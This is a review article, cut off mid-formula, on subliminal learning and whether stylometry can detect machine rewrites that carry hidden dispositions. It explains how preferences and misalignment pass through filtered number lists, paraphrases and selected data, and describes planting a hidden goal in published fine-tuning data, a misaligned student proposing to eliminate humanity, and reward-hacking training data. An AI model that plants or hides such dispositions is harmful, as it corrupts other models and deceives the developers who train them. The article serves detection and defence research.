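# Can Stylometry Detect Machine Rewrites That Carry Hidden Dispositions?

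## Hidden dispositions in training text and how a detector is scored

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one language model to another through training text whose content is unrelated to that trait. For example, if a model that prefers owls writes lists of numbers and a second model trains on them, the second model names the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. A tendency to give harmful answers can be transferred the same way. Filters that check the content of training text have little to detect in these cases, which raises the question of whether the wording can identify such text. An obvious method to try is stylometry, which measures writing style, mostly through frequencies of common words, letter sequences and grammatical patterns. Its classic use is to work out who wrote a disputed text.

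A hidden disposition is a preference or behavioural tendency that a model acquires from training text that does not state it. Text is disposition-carrying if training a model on it has this effect.

### How models come to train on other models' text

A language model predicts text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a number) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples from across the internet, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. In fine-tuning, a much smaller stage that comes afterwards, they train the model further on a chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images.

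*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) defines a system prompt as an instruction at the start of every input. A system prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

More and more fine-tuning data is synthetic, meaning a program made it. One common method is distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model and learns to imitate them. Distillation is inexpensive, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. In most subliminal learning experiments, though, the teacher is no stronger than the student. Both start as copies of the same model, which researchers call the shared base model even when it has already had some fine-tuning.

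In Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer who reviewed the main study of the effect for Nature, describes how someone could plant such text. They would give a model a hidden goal, publish useful fine-tuning data that the model wrote, and let other people fine-tune the same base model on it. The same transfer can happen by accident when a developer uses a model with an unnoticed fault to produce training data. Hollinsworth thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

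### The owl experiment

The main study is *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), which appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in Nature in April 2026.

1. The experimenters take a model and give it a system prompt that begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." This is the teacher.
2. They show the teacher a few numbers and ask it to continue the sequence. They repeat this thousands of times with different numbers.
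3. A filter throws out every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format, so no reference to owls can survive.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining replies. This is the student, and it never sees the owl prompt.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, in many different wordings, and count the owls.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reran the experiment with the original code and give the quantities for their version: 30,000 replies from each teacher, which they filtered and cut down to 10,000. The questions number 50. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, reused them and sampled 200 answers to each, so every percentage they report rests on 10,000 answers.

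Fine-tuning on number lists might shift a model's favourite animal for reasons unrelated to owls. As a control, a second student trains on numbers the same model generated without the owl prompt. Matched clean text is text like this, produced by the same model from the same requests but without the disposition.

The student of the trait-bearing teacher named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, against 12% for the control student, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Gisler and colleagues give the rise for owls as 48 percentage points. (The press release names the model as GPT-4.1. Gisler and colleagues used the smaller GPT-4.1 nano and describe this as following the original.)

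Cloud and colleagues got the same kind of result with code and with written-out reasoning for math problems, and Gisler and colleagues later got it with paraphrases of ordinary sentences. Harmful traits can be transmitted too. When the teacher was misaligned, meaning here that it tended to give harmful answers, its students picked up that tendency from number lists even after the experimenters had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. One student, when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed eliminating humanity to end suffering.

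Transfer mostly failed between different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student built on Qwen2.5, a model from another developer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o affected each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because both descend from the same checkpoint, a saved state of one model's weights. Consistent with this pattern, they proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any teacher output, whatever its topic, moves the student towards the teacher. Real fine-tuning takes many steps that are not especially small, so the theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

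The size of the effect varies a great deal. In the reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues, the Qwen student whose teacher loved Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, against about 0.06% for the control student. But Qwen students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. A third model family, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

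*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more basic limit. LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on to them. In the open models tested, subliminal learning appeared with LoRA add-ons of suitable size and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. It also faded when the system prompt at test time differed from the one in training. A Qwen student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under its training system prompt and in 12.9% with no system prompt, against 8.9% for the untouched model. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether this limit applied to GPT-4.1. Pretraining adjusts all the weights, so this evidence suggests that fine-tuning sets pose more risk than pretraining data, though none of these experiments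 pretrained a language model.

The teacher's prompt also does not reliably predict which trait the student acquires. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher told to favour emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 such tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. Those students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, about the same as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far above the original model (8%), so they had picked up the topic but not the teacher's attitude to it. A teacher's prompt is therefore a poor label for its text when testing a detector. The only way to establish that a text carries a disposition is to train a student on it and check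 whether the student acquires that disposition.

### What a rewrite could give away

If the teacher rewrites ordinary prose instead of listing numbers, a detector could look for leaked meaning, a recognisable style, or statistical patterns that affect only a model.

Leaked meaning is any hint of the disposition that a careful reader could notice. In the paraphrases that Gisler and colleagues collected from a dolphin-loving teacher, "wave" appeared five times, compared with once in the matched clean text. Each use fitted its sentence (one was about sound), and a difference of four in 10,000 samples is tiny. They also had the teacher paraphrase insults about dolphins, and found seven accepted paraphrases that softened or reversed the insult. Keyword lists, human readers and LLM judges (language models prompted to flag suspicious documents) can catch such leaks. A faithful paraphrase is a rewrite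 that has passed such a check, so that only the wording differs from the original.

Style is what can still vary when the meaning is fixed, and language models have a style of their own. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) counts how often 38 marker words, such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", appear. Papers that disclose using a model contain these words at 2.6 to 6.8 times the usual rate. People can learn to recognize this style and avoid it; the excess use of these words more than halved between 2023 and 2026. But a teacher with a disposition and its neutral copy may both overuse them, so stylometry can separate their texts only if the disposition itself shifts the style.

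Some patterns are specific to one model. Amjith and colleagues cite a finding by Zur and colleagues that, in one model, raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087", and that putting "087" in the prompt can make the model favour owls. Such pairings explain at most part of the transfer, since it persists when the training data leaves them out. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general account. The owl prompt acts much like a fixed set of numbers (a steering vector) added to the model's internal activity at each step. This vector nudges every choice the model makes, including choices between numbers, and the student learns to reproduce the nudge. The vector means "owl" inside that model, but something else or nothing in another. When Blank and colleagues applied a Qwen model's own owl-type vectors to it, the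 model got better at predicting the number lists it had written under the matching prompts, whereas an OLMo model given its own vectors got worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

A pattern that means nothing to people can still show up in word or number counts. If the owl teacher writes "087" more often than its neutral copy does, a frequency table will show the difference, but not its connection to owls. Experiments are needed to determine whether such differences are large enough to find. Cloud and colleagues made early attempts by prompting language models and by reading the data themselves, but these failed.

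### Who wrote it, did a machine write it, and what will it do?

Tools from stylometry and related fields measure different things, and it is easy to mistake one kind of result for another. Authorship attribution picks the author of a text from a list of candidates. An AI-text detector estimates whether a language model wrote or edited the text. A developer, however, wants to know how training on the text will affect a model.

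In the owl experiment, the same model generated both the disposition-carrying numbers and the matched clean numbers. A perfect attribution tool would therefore name the same author for both sets, and a perfect AI-text detector would flag both, so neither would help identify the safe set.

Training data can also instil a disposition without a teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used lists from an ordinary random number generator. They estimated how far training on each number would push a small Llama model towards or away from naming the elephant as its favourite animal, then made the training skip the 27% that pushed away from that answer most. The model's elephant answers rose from 17% to 80%, while skipping the same share at random had almost no effect. The note is preliminary, and the change came from the selection rather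 than the numbers themselves, but the lists had no author to attribute and no machine style to detect.

A text's effect also depends on the student model, as the failures between base models show, and on the rest of the training set. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at coding tasks, all of which came with an unusual instruction to care only about passing the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, no more than before training. When they mixed in clean examples with a normal instruction, so that the cheating examples made up only 20% of the data, the rate under the unusual instruction rose to 16%. The clean examples had taught the model to tie the bad behaviour to that instruction. So a document can be harmless in one dataset and harmful in another,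 and a detector given only the document has to predict its effect without any information about the training run.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose 10 of 100 documents carry a disposition and the other 90 are clean. A detector gives each document a suspicion score and flags the 17 that score above some threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition-carrying (10) | 8 | 2 |
| Clean (90) | 9 | 81 |

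The true positive rate is the share of bad documents that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of good documents that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Both rates are needed because a detector that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate. Even at the rates in this example, more than half of the flagged documents (9 of 17) are good. If only one of the hundred documents were bad, the same rates would give about ten false alarms and at most one correct flag.

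Lowering the threshold catches more bad documents but also flags more good ones. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it is the chance that the detector scores a random bad document above a random good one. For example, 10 bad and 90 good documents make 900 pairs, and if the bad document scores higher in 810 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the AUROC is well below 0.5, the detector tends to score good documents higher, so reversing its scores would make it useful. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no one would use because they flag half the good documents, so a detector with a high AUROC may still catch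 few bad documents at a low false positive rate.

The detector in the table is a document-level filter, which classifies each document separately and removes the ones it flags. A corpus-level test checks only whether a whole collection differs from a reference. Suppose that all 100 documents come from one suspect teacher and that a certain word appears in 30 of them. In a large body of matched clean text, the word appears in 20 of every 100 documents. As a document-level filter the word is nearly useless, with a true positive rate of 30%, a false positive rate of 20% and an AUROC of 0.55. But a clean collection of 100 would contain the word in 30 or more documents only about once in 90 tries, so the result is fair evidence that the collection differs from clean text, although it does not single out any document. The analyst must choose the word beforehand, because a search through 10,000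 words should produce around a hundred results this surprising by chance alone. A corpus-level test also has true and false positive rates, but measuring them takes many collections, because each collection counts as a single case.

Researchers already use corpus-level methods to estimate how much text is machine-made. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) treats a collection as a mixture, (1 − α)P + αQ, where P is the distribution of human-written documents, Q is the distribution of AI-generated ones and α is the AI share to be estimated. Saad and Ting fitted a related model to 207,111 astronomy papers and estimated that 54% of 2025 papers had machine assistance. This estimate describes the population and doesn't show whether any particular paper had assistance. To check for false positives, they ran the same procedure on neutral words such as "galaxy", where any machine assistance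 it found had to be an error.

The largest uncertainty in the estimate came from the reference rate, which is how often astronomers would write "delve" today if language models did not exist. Nobody can observe that rate, and a different assumption about it could raise the estimate by as much as 26 points. Experiments on subliminal learning avoid this problem because the experimenter can run the teacher again without its prompt to produce matched clean text. A developer who downloads a dataset of unknown origin has no such text to compare it with.

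## How rewritten text passes on a disposition

A teacher model can choose freely at almost every step when it writes a list of random numbers, but it has far less freedom when it paraphrases, because the original sentence fixes the meaning and many of the words. In March 2026, Gisler and colleagues tested whether the remaining choices are enough to pass on a preference.

### Faithful paraphrases

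Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote three sets of 1,000 sentences. One set had nothing to do with animals (one sentence explained how microscopes magnify small objects), and the other two insulted dolphins and eagles. GPT-4.1 nano then paraphrased the sentences, either with a system prompt about loving a particular animal or, for the matched clean text, with no system prompt. In both cases, the request was to preserve the original intent and act as "a lens, not a filter".

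Each teacher wrote 15 or 16 paraphrases of every animal-free sentence and 50 of every insult. An LLM judge scored the fidelity of each paraphrase from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or less. They also discarded refusals, comments about the task and, for the animal-free sentences, any paraphrase with a word linked to the animal, such as "ocean", "dive" or "pod" for dolphins. In the dolphin and eagle runs, the judge accepted 84–87% of the animal-free paraphrases but only 39–59% of the paraphrased insults. A second judge disagreed with 1–2% of these acceptances, sometimes only because the paraphrase began with a stray "Sure!". The researchers read the samples that the second judge rejected but did no wider human check of fidelity.

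Each student trained on 10,000 pairs of a request and an accepted paraphrase, then answered the 50 questions about its favourite animal. The table gives the share of answers that named the teacher's animal.

| Animal | Sentences | Before training | Student of neutral teacher | Student of animal-loving teacher | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Animal-free | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | +19.1 |
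| Dolphin | Insults | 31.8% | 34.4% | 52.5% | +18.1 |
| Eagle | Animal-free | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | +11.1 |
| Eagle | Insults | 14.0% | 13.5% | 26.3% | +12.8 |
| Owl | Animal-free | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | +3.6 |
| Elephant | Animal-free | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | +2.6 |
| Wolf | Animal-free | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | +2.1 |

The effects for elephants and wolves are small but statistically significant, and the effect for owls could be due to chance. Earlier runs with dogs and flies, which used a different paraphrasing instruction, showed no effect. The ranking depends partly on whether effects are measured as ratios. The wolf student named wolves 1.6 times as often as its control, about the same ratio as for dolphins and eagles.

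The neutral teacher's animal-free paraphrases alone raised the eagle answers by 5 points, so a comparison with the untrained model would have overstated the eagle effect by half. At least for owls, the effect is also much weaker than with numbers, at 3.6 points compared with the 48 that Cloud and colleagues reported. Gisler and colleagues suspect this is partly because the paraphrases lacked variety, since all 10,000 came from at most 1,000 different sentences.

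The insults did not consistently weaken the transfer. Students developed a preference for dolphins even when trained on sentences that called dolphins vicious bullies. Frequent mentions of the animal can't explain this, because the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults did not significantly raise the preference. They did not lower it either, so training a student to reproduce an insult seems to have little effect on its preference. Text that argued against the animal in the student's own voice might do more to block the transfer, but the experiment did not include any.

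Some words did differ in frequency. The eagle-loving teacher used "decide" 29 times and "countless" 24 times, while the neutral teacher used each once. Neither word has much to do with eagles. These are the most extreme cases from a search through the whole vocabulary. Repeated paraphrases of one sentence also tend to share words, so the 29 uses might come from only a few sentences. The counts justify a proper test, but they don't show that the preference caused the difference.

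In June 2026 Blank and colleagues got the same kind of transfer in another model. Their teacher, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with a preference for tigers, paraphrased the answers in Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses, and the student acquired the preference. The experiment followed a design by Bozoukov and colleagues, who had used paraphrases in December 2025 to pass on misalignment as well, whereas Gisler and colleagues tested only animal preferences.

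### Transfer between model families

Gisler and colleagues and Blank and colleagues both used copies of one model as teacher and student. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that less constrained text can influence students from other model families. They prompted a teacher to favour a person, country or religion while it gave short answers to everyday requests, then removed the answers that referred to the target.

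The main targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The teachers were Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The students included GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2, and the disposition passed to the student in nearly every combination of teacher, target and student. For example, when asked for a favourite in the relevant category, GPT-4.1 trained on Gemma's text named Reagan in 80% of its answers, Catholicism in 64%, the United Kingdom in 50% and Stalin in 33%. The rates were near zero for students of the unprompted teacher. The main failure occurred when GPT-4.1 was the teacher and admiration for Stalin was the disposition, possibly because the model would not take on that role.

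The strength of the effect is hard to predict. Three more students trained on text from the same Gemma teacher:

| Student | Names Reagan | Names Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

The newer Gemma model was the least affected by the Reagan data, so a closer relationship to the teacher did not guarantee a stronger effect. In a separate test with 30 public figures, many of the figures gained, and more gained in larger students. Figures that a student already favored tended to gain more, but this pattern was noisy in the largest model.

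The effect of a mixed dataset depended on the share of affected text. A set of 2,000 affected and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000. Some earlier work on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase sets off, found that the absolute number of bad examples mattered instead. If the dependence on share holds more generally, a few thousand affected documents would have little effect in a very large and otherwise clean dataset. But this comparison used at most 10,000 examples, so that is a long extrapolation.

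The effect also depended on how open-ended the requests were. When Draganov and colleagues trained the Gemma-3 student on 5,000 answers to very open-ended requests, such as writing a story, it named Catholicism more than half the time. With 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended requests, it did so less than 20% of the time. Answers to narrow requests also contributed, since adding them to the open-ended ones worked better than adding clean text.

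The teacher could choose what to say in these answers as well as how to say it, which leaves more room for leaked meaning than a faithful paraphrase would. In the set that favoured the United Kingdom, one list of things people forget for a party included "bin liners", a British term. Such hints probably don't explain the whole effect, since it survived both a filter given the target and a rewrite by another model. Even so, the result does not show that wording alone can carry a disposition between model families. Gisler and colleagues did not test that with their stricter method.

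### Why any output can pull a student towards its teacher

The core of the theorem by Cloud and colleagues, which *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) restates, takes only a few lines of algebra.

Suppose teacher and student both start from the weights θ₀, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. For any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ. Here J, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between the outputs. That step changes its weights by

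ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, take the dot product of the two changes:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖².

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it is never negative, and it is positive whenever the teacher's change affects the output. The algebra doesn't depend on the input's topic, so the input can be a request for numbers or for a paraphrase.

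The same algebra shows why the starting point matters. Models that start from different weights have different Jacobians, so the product is no longer a square and can have either sign. A step that imitates the teacher's numbers may then move the student in an unhelpful direction or none in particular. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also relies on equal Jacobians in its one-step derivation. It adds that the pull weakens when the student is trained on few outputs compared with the number of internal features that feed them.

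This result differs from the paraphrase experiment in two ways. First, real training takes many steps, and the student's Jacobian changes over them. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) found evidence that the pull continues over many steps in a small network for handwritten digits, but that network is much simpler than a language model. Second, the theorem assumes the teacher's weights have changed, whereas a teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as the student. The theorem applies to such a teacher only to the extent that the prompt acts like a small change of weights.

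The theorem is discouraging for detection because it allows any kind of text to carry a trait. It doesn't rule detection out, though, because it leaves open how much that text must differ from clean text.

### A few decisive words

A teacher's preference can change its text only by changing some of its word choices. Schrodi and colleagues, whose work Nief and colleagues summarise, looked for these choices in number lists and found the signal at divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. When they left these tokens out of the training signal, the preference no longer transferred.

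As a made-up example, suppose two teachers paraphrase the sentence "The software update greatly improved system performance." The neutral teacher would replace "greatly" with "significantly", the dolphin-loving teacher prefers "dramatically", and the two agree on every other word. The student can learn about the dolphin prompt only from that one word. Because "dramatically" is an ordinary word, a reader who sees only the paraphrase has no reason to suspect it.

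Stylometry would have trouble detecting this because it usually averages over hundreds of common words. Most words would be identical in the two versions and would dilute the difference. Counting only the right words could work better if the same substitutions recur across many documents, but the analyst would need to know which words to count. Schrodi and colleagues found divergence tokens in numerical data, and Gisler and colleagues point out that it is unknown whether these tokens also explain transfer through paraphrases.

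### A steering vector, or noise?

Divergence tokens mark only where the signal is. To explain how a choice between two adverbs can make a model like dolphins, Blank and colleagues point to the steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that the student learns from the teacher.

They estimated this vector by averaging the difference in the model's activity with the trait prompt and with a neutral one. Then they intervened on it:

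- When they removed the vector from a prompted teacher while it wrote number lists, students picked up almost none of the trait.
- When they added the vector to a model with no trait prompt, its number lists did pass on the trait.
- In a trained student, resetting activity along the learned direction to its original value removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

The vector also helps predict which preferences will transfer. For 16 animals, the researchers added each animal's vector to the untrained model and counted how often it named that animal. In Qwen, that count correlated at about 0.75 with how often a trained student named the animal. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the untrained model, and those four preferences did not transfer. In the paraphrase experiment with tigers, one vector also accounted for much of the effect.

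Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute part of this account. They compared teachers given a system prompt with teachers that had a steering vector added directly. Students of the steered teachers learned to imitate the vector, but students of the prompted teachers did not, even though their preferences changed about as much or more.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the two groups defined the vector. Blank and colleagues measured the effect of a prompt about loving cats. Hadley and Gultepe measured the model's activity on "Tell me about cats" and subtracted the average over 55 animals. A student could imitate the effect of the prompt about loving cats without showing much of the general cat direction. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried to train a single vector directly on the prompted teacher's numbers, and the difference in definitions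 does not explain why that failed too. Blank and colleagues also say the vector does not account for the whole effect in Qwen.

Hadley and Gultepe then asked whether the link between an animal and its numbers comes from meaning or is an accident of the model's weights. If it comes from meaning, a cat-loving model might write more nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy model as both teacher and student. Noise should blur learned meanings but create new accidental links. The transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in Llama, which supports the accidental explanation but doesn't rule out a contribution from meaning.

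If the links are accidental, text from a lion-loving teacher need not resemble text from a tiger-loving one, and a detector that learned to recognise one might fail on the other. But the links do seem to have some pattern. Zhao and Zhong found that transfer from one trait to another forms clusters in all the models and kinds of data they analysed. The text also contains enough information for a method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) to reconstruct a prompt about loving dogs from a dog-loving teacher's data.

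### Word associations that models share

Text from Gemma can change GPT-4.1, and quirks of one model's weights cannot easily explain this. Draganov and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from associations that all large language models learn from human writing, where certain wordings and ways of framing a subject go together with certain people, places and beliefs. A teacher that favours the United Kingdom may drift towards wording associated with it even when answering a question about parties, and a student from another model family may pick up the preference because it has learned the same associations.

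This would explain why open-ended requests work better, since they give the teacher more chances to drift. It also fits the finding that the effect survived when another model reworded the text, provided the framing remains when the words change. And it could reconcile the results with the failures in section 1. Cloud and colleagues mostly saw no transfer between families, and according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), one proposed reason is that they used numbers, which have few associations of this kind.

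No one has yet identified the wording responsible, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. One result fits it badly. Draganov and colleagues used a steering vector to push a small Gemma model towards a target, and the model wrote text that openly praised the target. In most settings, students trained on this text named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time, far less often than students of prompted teachers did. If favourable associations were sufficient, such blatant text should have worked very well. The students were a larger Gemma model and OLMo-2, so the result does not contradict Blank and colleagues' claim about copies of the same model.

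Of these mechanisms, shared associations would be the easiest for stylometry to detect. They are facts about human language, so an analyst could look for them without access to the teacher, for example by counting British expressions. The analyst would still need some idea of the target.

### Selecting text instead of writing it

Long and Paulo instilled a preference by selecting among random numbers. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, do something similar with text. Their method, Logit-Linear Selection, keeps only the examples in an existing dataset that lean slightly towards a chosen behaviour.

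It starts with a system prompt s that describes the behaviour, such as an instruction to reply in Spanish. For a request p and a response r, a language model gives the response some probability with the prompt and another without it. The score of the example is

log Pr(r | s, p) − log Pr(r | p).

If the system prompt raises the probability of a response from 0.0010 to 0.0012, the score is log 1.2, or about 0.18. A response that the prompt makes less likely has a negative score.

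The researchers apply this to preference data, in which every request comes with a preferred and a rejected response and the student learns to favour the preferred one. They subtract the rejected response's score from the preferred one's and keep the examples with the highest results. The original dataset contained no Spanish, but a student trained on the selected examples answered in Spanish. Students trained on other selections developed a liking for an animal or object, or took on the character of an evil ruler.

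The explanation rests on a regularity in language models. The log-probability of a response is approximately a dot product of two vectors, one for the system prompt and one for the request and response together:

log Pr(r | s, p) ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s)⟩.

The vectors have around 10,000 entries each, far fewer than the number of possible prompts and responses. Each training example therefore points at least slightly towards or away from any given behaviour, even if its content is unrelated to that behaviour.

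Small leanings in individual examples can add up, even if no single example is unusual. Suppose the examples in a set of 20,000 push a model towards or away from a behaviour by amounts that follow a bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a developer picks 10,000 at random, the pushes mostly cancel and the total is usually within 150 of zero. If the developer instead picks the 10,000 with the highest values, the total is about 8,000.

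The same formula applies to both selection and rewriting. If a prompted teacher writes the responses itself, their average score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so it cannot be negative. A teacher with a disposition therefore writes text that leans towards it on average, even before any filtering. Selection produces a similar lean by choosing from existing text.

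The selected data also affects models with different architectures. In the lecture *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, Shetty (2026), one of the researchers, says this may be because the linear relations between prompts and responses are similar across language models. This explanation resembles the idea of shared word associations, but it is more precise and does not require the associations to make sense to people.

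Aden-Ali and colleagues expect the method to be less effective for ordinary fine-tuning data, where each request has a single response and the examples are less varied. A filter that only selects from human-written documents might therefore have a weaker effect than one that selects from preference pairs.

Selection is a serious problem for authorship attribution. If people wrote the original documents, an attribution tool and an AI-text detector can both be right about every document, yet the selected set still carries the disposition. But selection can change the mix of documents, so a corpus-level test that compares the selected set with the full dataset might show that some words or topics have become more common.

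### Where the effect weakens or disappears

The kind of text affects how strongly a disposition transfers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences transferred in all eight new types of training task, with effects ranging from strong to weak. Lists of names passed on preferences for all nine animals tested. Van der Weijden and colleagues had teacher models continue chess openings and found a weaker effect than with numbers. They also found that lists of one-digit numbers transferred preferences more strongly than lists of three-digit numbers, although they had expected shorter numbers to carry less of a signal. A plausible reason is that the same small shift is easier to learn when it is spread over ten symbols rather than a thousand.

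The same study also found a stronger effect in Qwen than in Gemma, and preferences for politicians transferred better than preferences for animals. Training sometimes disrupted other behavior too. Qwen gave a valid one-word answer about animals 99% of the time before training on numbers generated by a teacher with the trait, but only about 50% of the time afterwards.

Failure to find an effect in one setup is weak evidence that a model is immune. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral, but they used only one size of LoRA add-on, and Nief and colleagues found that the best size varies. In Qwen, a preference for cats transferred best with an add-on of rank 8 (rank is a measure of its size), while a preference for eagles transferred weakly at rank 8 and strongly at rank 64. Results for Llama-3.1-8B also differ between studies. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal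 learning in it, but Blank and colleagues did, and Hadley and Gultepe's student models named the teacher's animal almost every time.

Context can matter even more than the size of the add-on. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers written by a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student named wolves in up to 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in only about 1% under Qwen's usual prompt. In students trained with a system prompt containing the word "Qwen", switching on the add-on only at that word recovered most of the effect. The preference seems to have become tied to words present throughout training. A developer who tests the student under a different prompt could therefore miss a disposition that would appear in use.

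The largest dispute is about LoRA. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA because the effect first rises and then falls as the LoRA add-on grows, and disappears when all the weights are trainable. Blank and colleagues also saw no transferred preference under full fine-tuning in three models, but found that it could still pass on a steering vector, though more weakly and less consistently. They therefore interpret low-rank training as amplifying a general process enough to change what the student says.

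Cloud and colleagues give another reason not to tie the effect to LoRA alone, because they also produced it in small image classifiers, where a single step of plain gradient descent was enough. In language models, Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent failed, while Adam, a common method that adjusts the step size for each weight, worked. They could not reproduce a result by Nief and colleagues in which a carefully tuned version of plain gradient descent did work.

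Even if the effect requires LoRA, the risk to fine-tuning remains. Nief and colleagues note that LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning services, where customers bring datasets from outside. The effect can also continue past the first student. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* trained models in chains and found that a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones.

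## Authorship attribution and what a machine rewrite does to it

Stylometry grew out of disputes about who wrote a text. In 1440 Lorenzo Valla showed that the Donation of Constantine was a forgery. In the document, a fourth-century emperor supposedly gave the Roman Empire to the Catholic Church, but its language came from about 400 years after his death. Later scholars replaced close reading with counting. If a paraphrasing model leaves traces of a disposition in its wording, their methods are the natural ones to try first.

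### Why small words identify authors

In 1963 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace published a statistical study of the Federalist Papers. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote these essays under a shared pseudonym in 1787–88 to urge Americans to ratify the Constitution, and historians disagreed over whether Hamilton or Madison wrote 12 of them.

Hamilton and Madison wrote about the same subjects, so words such as "war" or "executive", whose rates depend mainly on the topic, were of little use for telling them apart. Mosteller and Wallace counted filler words such as "an", "of" and "upon", which one person tends to use at a steady rate whatever the topic. The blogger dynomight, in *Pseudpocalypse*, summarises their comparison of 48 papers by Hamilton with 50 by Madison, which found that Madison favoured "by" and Hamilton favoured "to". Mosteller and Wallace concluded that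 Madison wrote all 12 disputed papers.

Linguists call these small grammatical words function words. They are common enough to count in a text of moderate length, and writers rarely think about them.

One such word can be strong evidence of who wrote a text. Suppose one author uses "upon" 3 times per 1,000 words and another uses it 0.2 times. In a 2,000-word essay, the first author would use it 6 times on average and the second 0.4 times. If the uses fall at random, the chance of finding none is e⁻⁶, or 0.25%, for the first author and e⁻⁰·⁴, or 67%, for the second. The second author is therefore about 270 times as likely as the first to write an essay of this length without "upon". Mosteller and Wallace combined evidence of this kind from many words.

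Short sequences of characters, called character n-grams, work for similar reasons. The word "walking" contains the three-letter sequences "wal", "alk", "lki", "kin" and "ing". Counts of such sequences reflect a writer's preferred word endings, spelling, punctuation and spacing, and a program can collect them without analysing grammar. They depend more on topic than function words do, since "wal" is more common in an article about walls.

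### Burrows's Delta

John Burrows introduced the best-known measure of stylistic distance, Delta, in 2002. It compares how often two texts use the most common words, after putting the words on the same scale. For each word i, the analyst takes its frequency f in a text, subtracts the word's mean frequency μ in a reference collection, and divides by its standard deviation σ there:

zᵢ = (fᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

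The Delta between a disputed text D and a candidate author A is the average absolute difference between these scores over n words:

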